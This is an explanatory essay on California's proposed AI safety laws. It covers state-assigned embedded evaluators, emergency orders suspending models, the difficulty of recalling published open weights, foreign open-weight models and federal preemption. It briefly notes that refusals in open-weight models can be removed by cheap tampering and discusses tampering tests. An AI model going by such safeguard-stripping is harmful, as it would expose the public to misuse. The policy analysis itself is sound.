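When Newsom announced the November report, he accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The same criticism applies to some extent to SB 53. According to the Governor, the report instead proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release.

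That group of companies is so wide that a baseline suited to OpenAI could be far too expensive for a business that fine-tunes small models, while one that every business could afford might require little from OpenAI. AB 1 partly avoids this problem by reserving its strongest duties for large frontier developers.

Those companies would have to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts working inside the company. The state would assign them, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. SB 1047 would have let developers hire their own auditors for a yearly check. An embedded evaluator could notice a missing tampering test before the weights are released, while a yearly audit may not find it until months afterward.

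California has started to build the necessary auditing profession. In September 2026, Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

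AI evaluators could become too deferential to the companies they assess. American supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks. Rotating AI evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. Few people can run a serious tampering attack on a frontier model, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a state can.

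### Emergency orders

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says the orders could also force a company to disclose information about a critical safety incident.

An emergency order can take effect quickly on a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. Such an order can also be blunt, since this one led to Americans losing access even though it restricted only exports to foreigners.

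Nothing comparable can happen once weights are public. Suppose people download Northlake's model 100,000 times a day and an emergency order arrives on the tenth day. Northlake can take down its own page, and model-sharing websites might remove their copies, but people will already have downloaded the model about a million times. If 99.9% of those copies disappeared, 1,000 would remain, and any one holder could redistribute the model worldwide. The holders may be anonymous or abroad, and they can run their copies on machines with no internet connection. The EU's power to order a "recall" has the same limit.

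For open weights, an emergency power is useful mainly before publication. AB 1's requirement to assess a model before release would help, because the state needs warning of a dangerous release. A staged release would give officials more time to act on that warning.

There is a case for letting officials block a model's publication on weaker evidence than they would need to switch off a hosted model, because they can reverse a mistaken block but not a mistaken release. However, a series of short delays could become an indefinite ban that nobody has properly justified. A time limit and quick access to a judge would reduce that risk by requiring officials to produce better evidence or let the release go ahead.

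### Foreign open-weight models

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, with no exception for foreign companies, but it is harder to enforce against them. If a laboratory has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, California may win a judgment and never collect the money. SB 53's fines also do not apply to a laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue, even if its model is very capable.

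The EU has somewhat more leverage. A foreign developer that offers a model with systemic risk on the EU market must appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, a market most developers would not want to lose. Neither measure stops someone in the EU from downloading the weights from a website hosted elsewhere.

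American hosts are easier to regulate. The Manhattan Institute notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer Chinese open-weight models on their own servers. A regulator could require those companies to screen requests and check their customers, which would protect against misuse by people who rent access. SB 53 mostly doesn't cover these hosts because its duties fall on whoever trained the model. Screening by hosts also wouldn't stop an attacker who owns enough chips to run the model privately.

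Export controls can limit which foreigners use an American model or buy the chips to train their own, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. They also can't make secret again American weights that are already on the internet.

Foreign releases limit how much safety one country can gain by withholding its own models. If open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six to twelve months, keeping a dangerous American model private may leave roughly that much time before a foreign one makes the same capabilities available to everyone. Vaccine makers and security teams could use those months to prepare if someone warns them which capabilities to expect.

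### Federal preemption

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would for three years preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. According to Newsweek, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development.

The draft's effect would depend on what "development" means. An order to stop training a model is clearly about development. An order to stop people from using a finished model may not be, and California would probably argue that publishing weights isn't development either. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it does not specifically regulate AI. The draft could therefore end a state's power to enforce a published safety plan while still letting victims sue the developer for negligence.

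A separate Senate draft would create a federal duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it, and nobody had published a text.

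In outline, the Senate draft resembles SB 1047, which also combined a duty of care with a limit on dangerous releases. But the draft would let the government act first and leave the company to sue. This suits open weights much better, because a lawsuit after the weights are published comes too late.

The duty may be weaker than it sounds, because a company can design a model with the goal of preventing disaster and still publish it with refusals that cost $100 to remove. Unless the final text covers the decision to release and accounts for what the model can do after tampering, a developer could defend itself by citing its good intentions. The senators also disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar says any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

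There are good reasons to prefer a national rule. A California order to suspend a model could shut off users in Texas or halt training in an Ohio data centre, although voters in those states had no say in it. Developers would also find one set of tests easier to follow than several conflicting ones. But if Congress overrode state laws before federal testing was ready, protection would be weaker in the meantime than it is now, and nobody could later withdraw any model weights that companies had published. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until a federal agency had issued its standards and started testing.

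Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on the legislation. The new Congress begins on January 3, so California and Congress may be writing competing rules at the same time.
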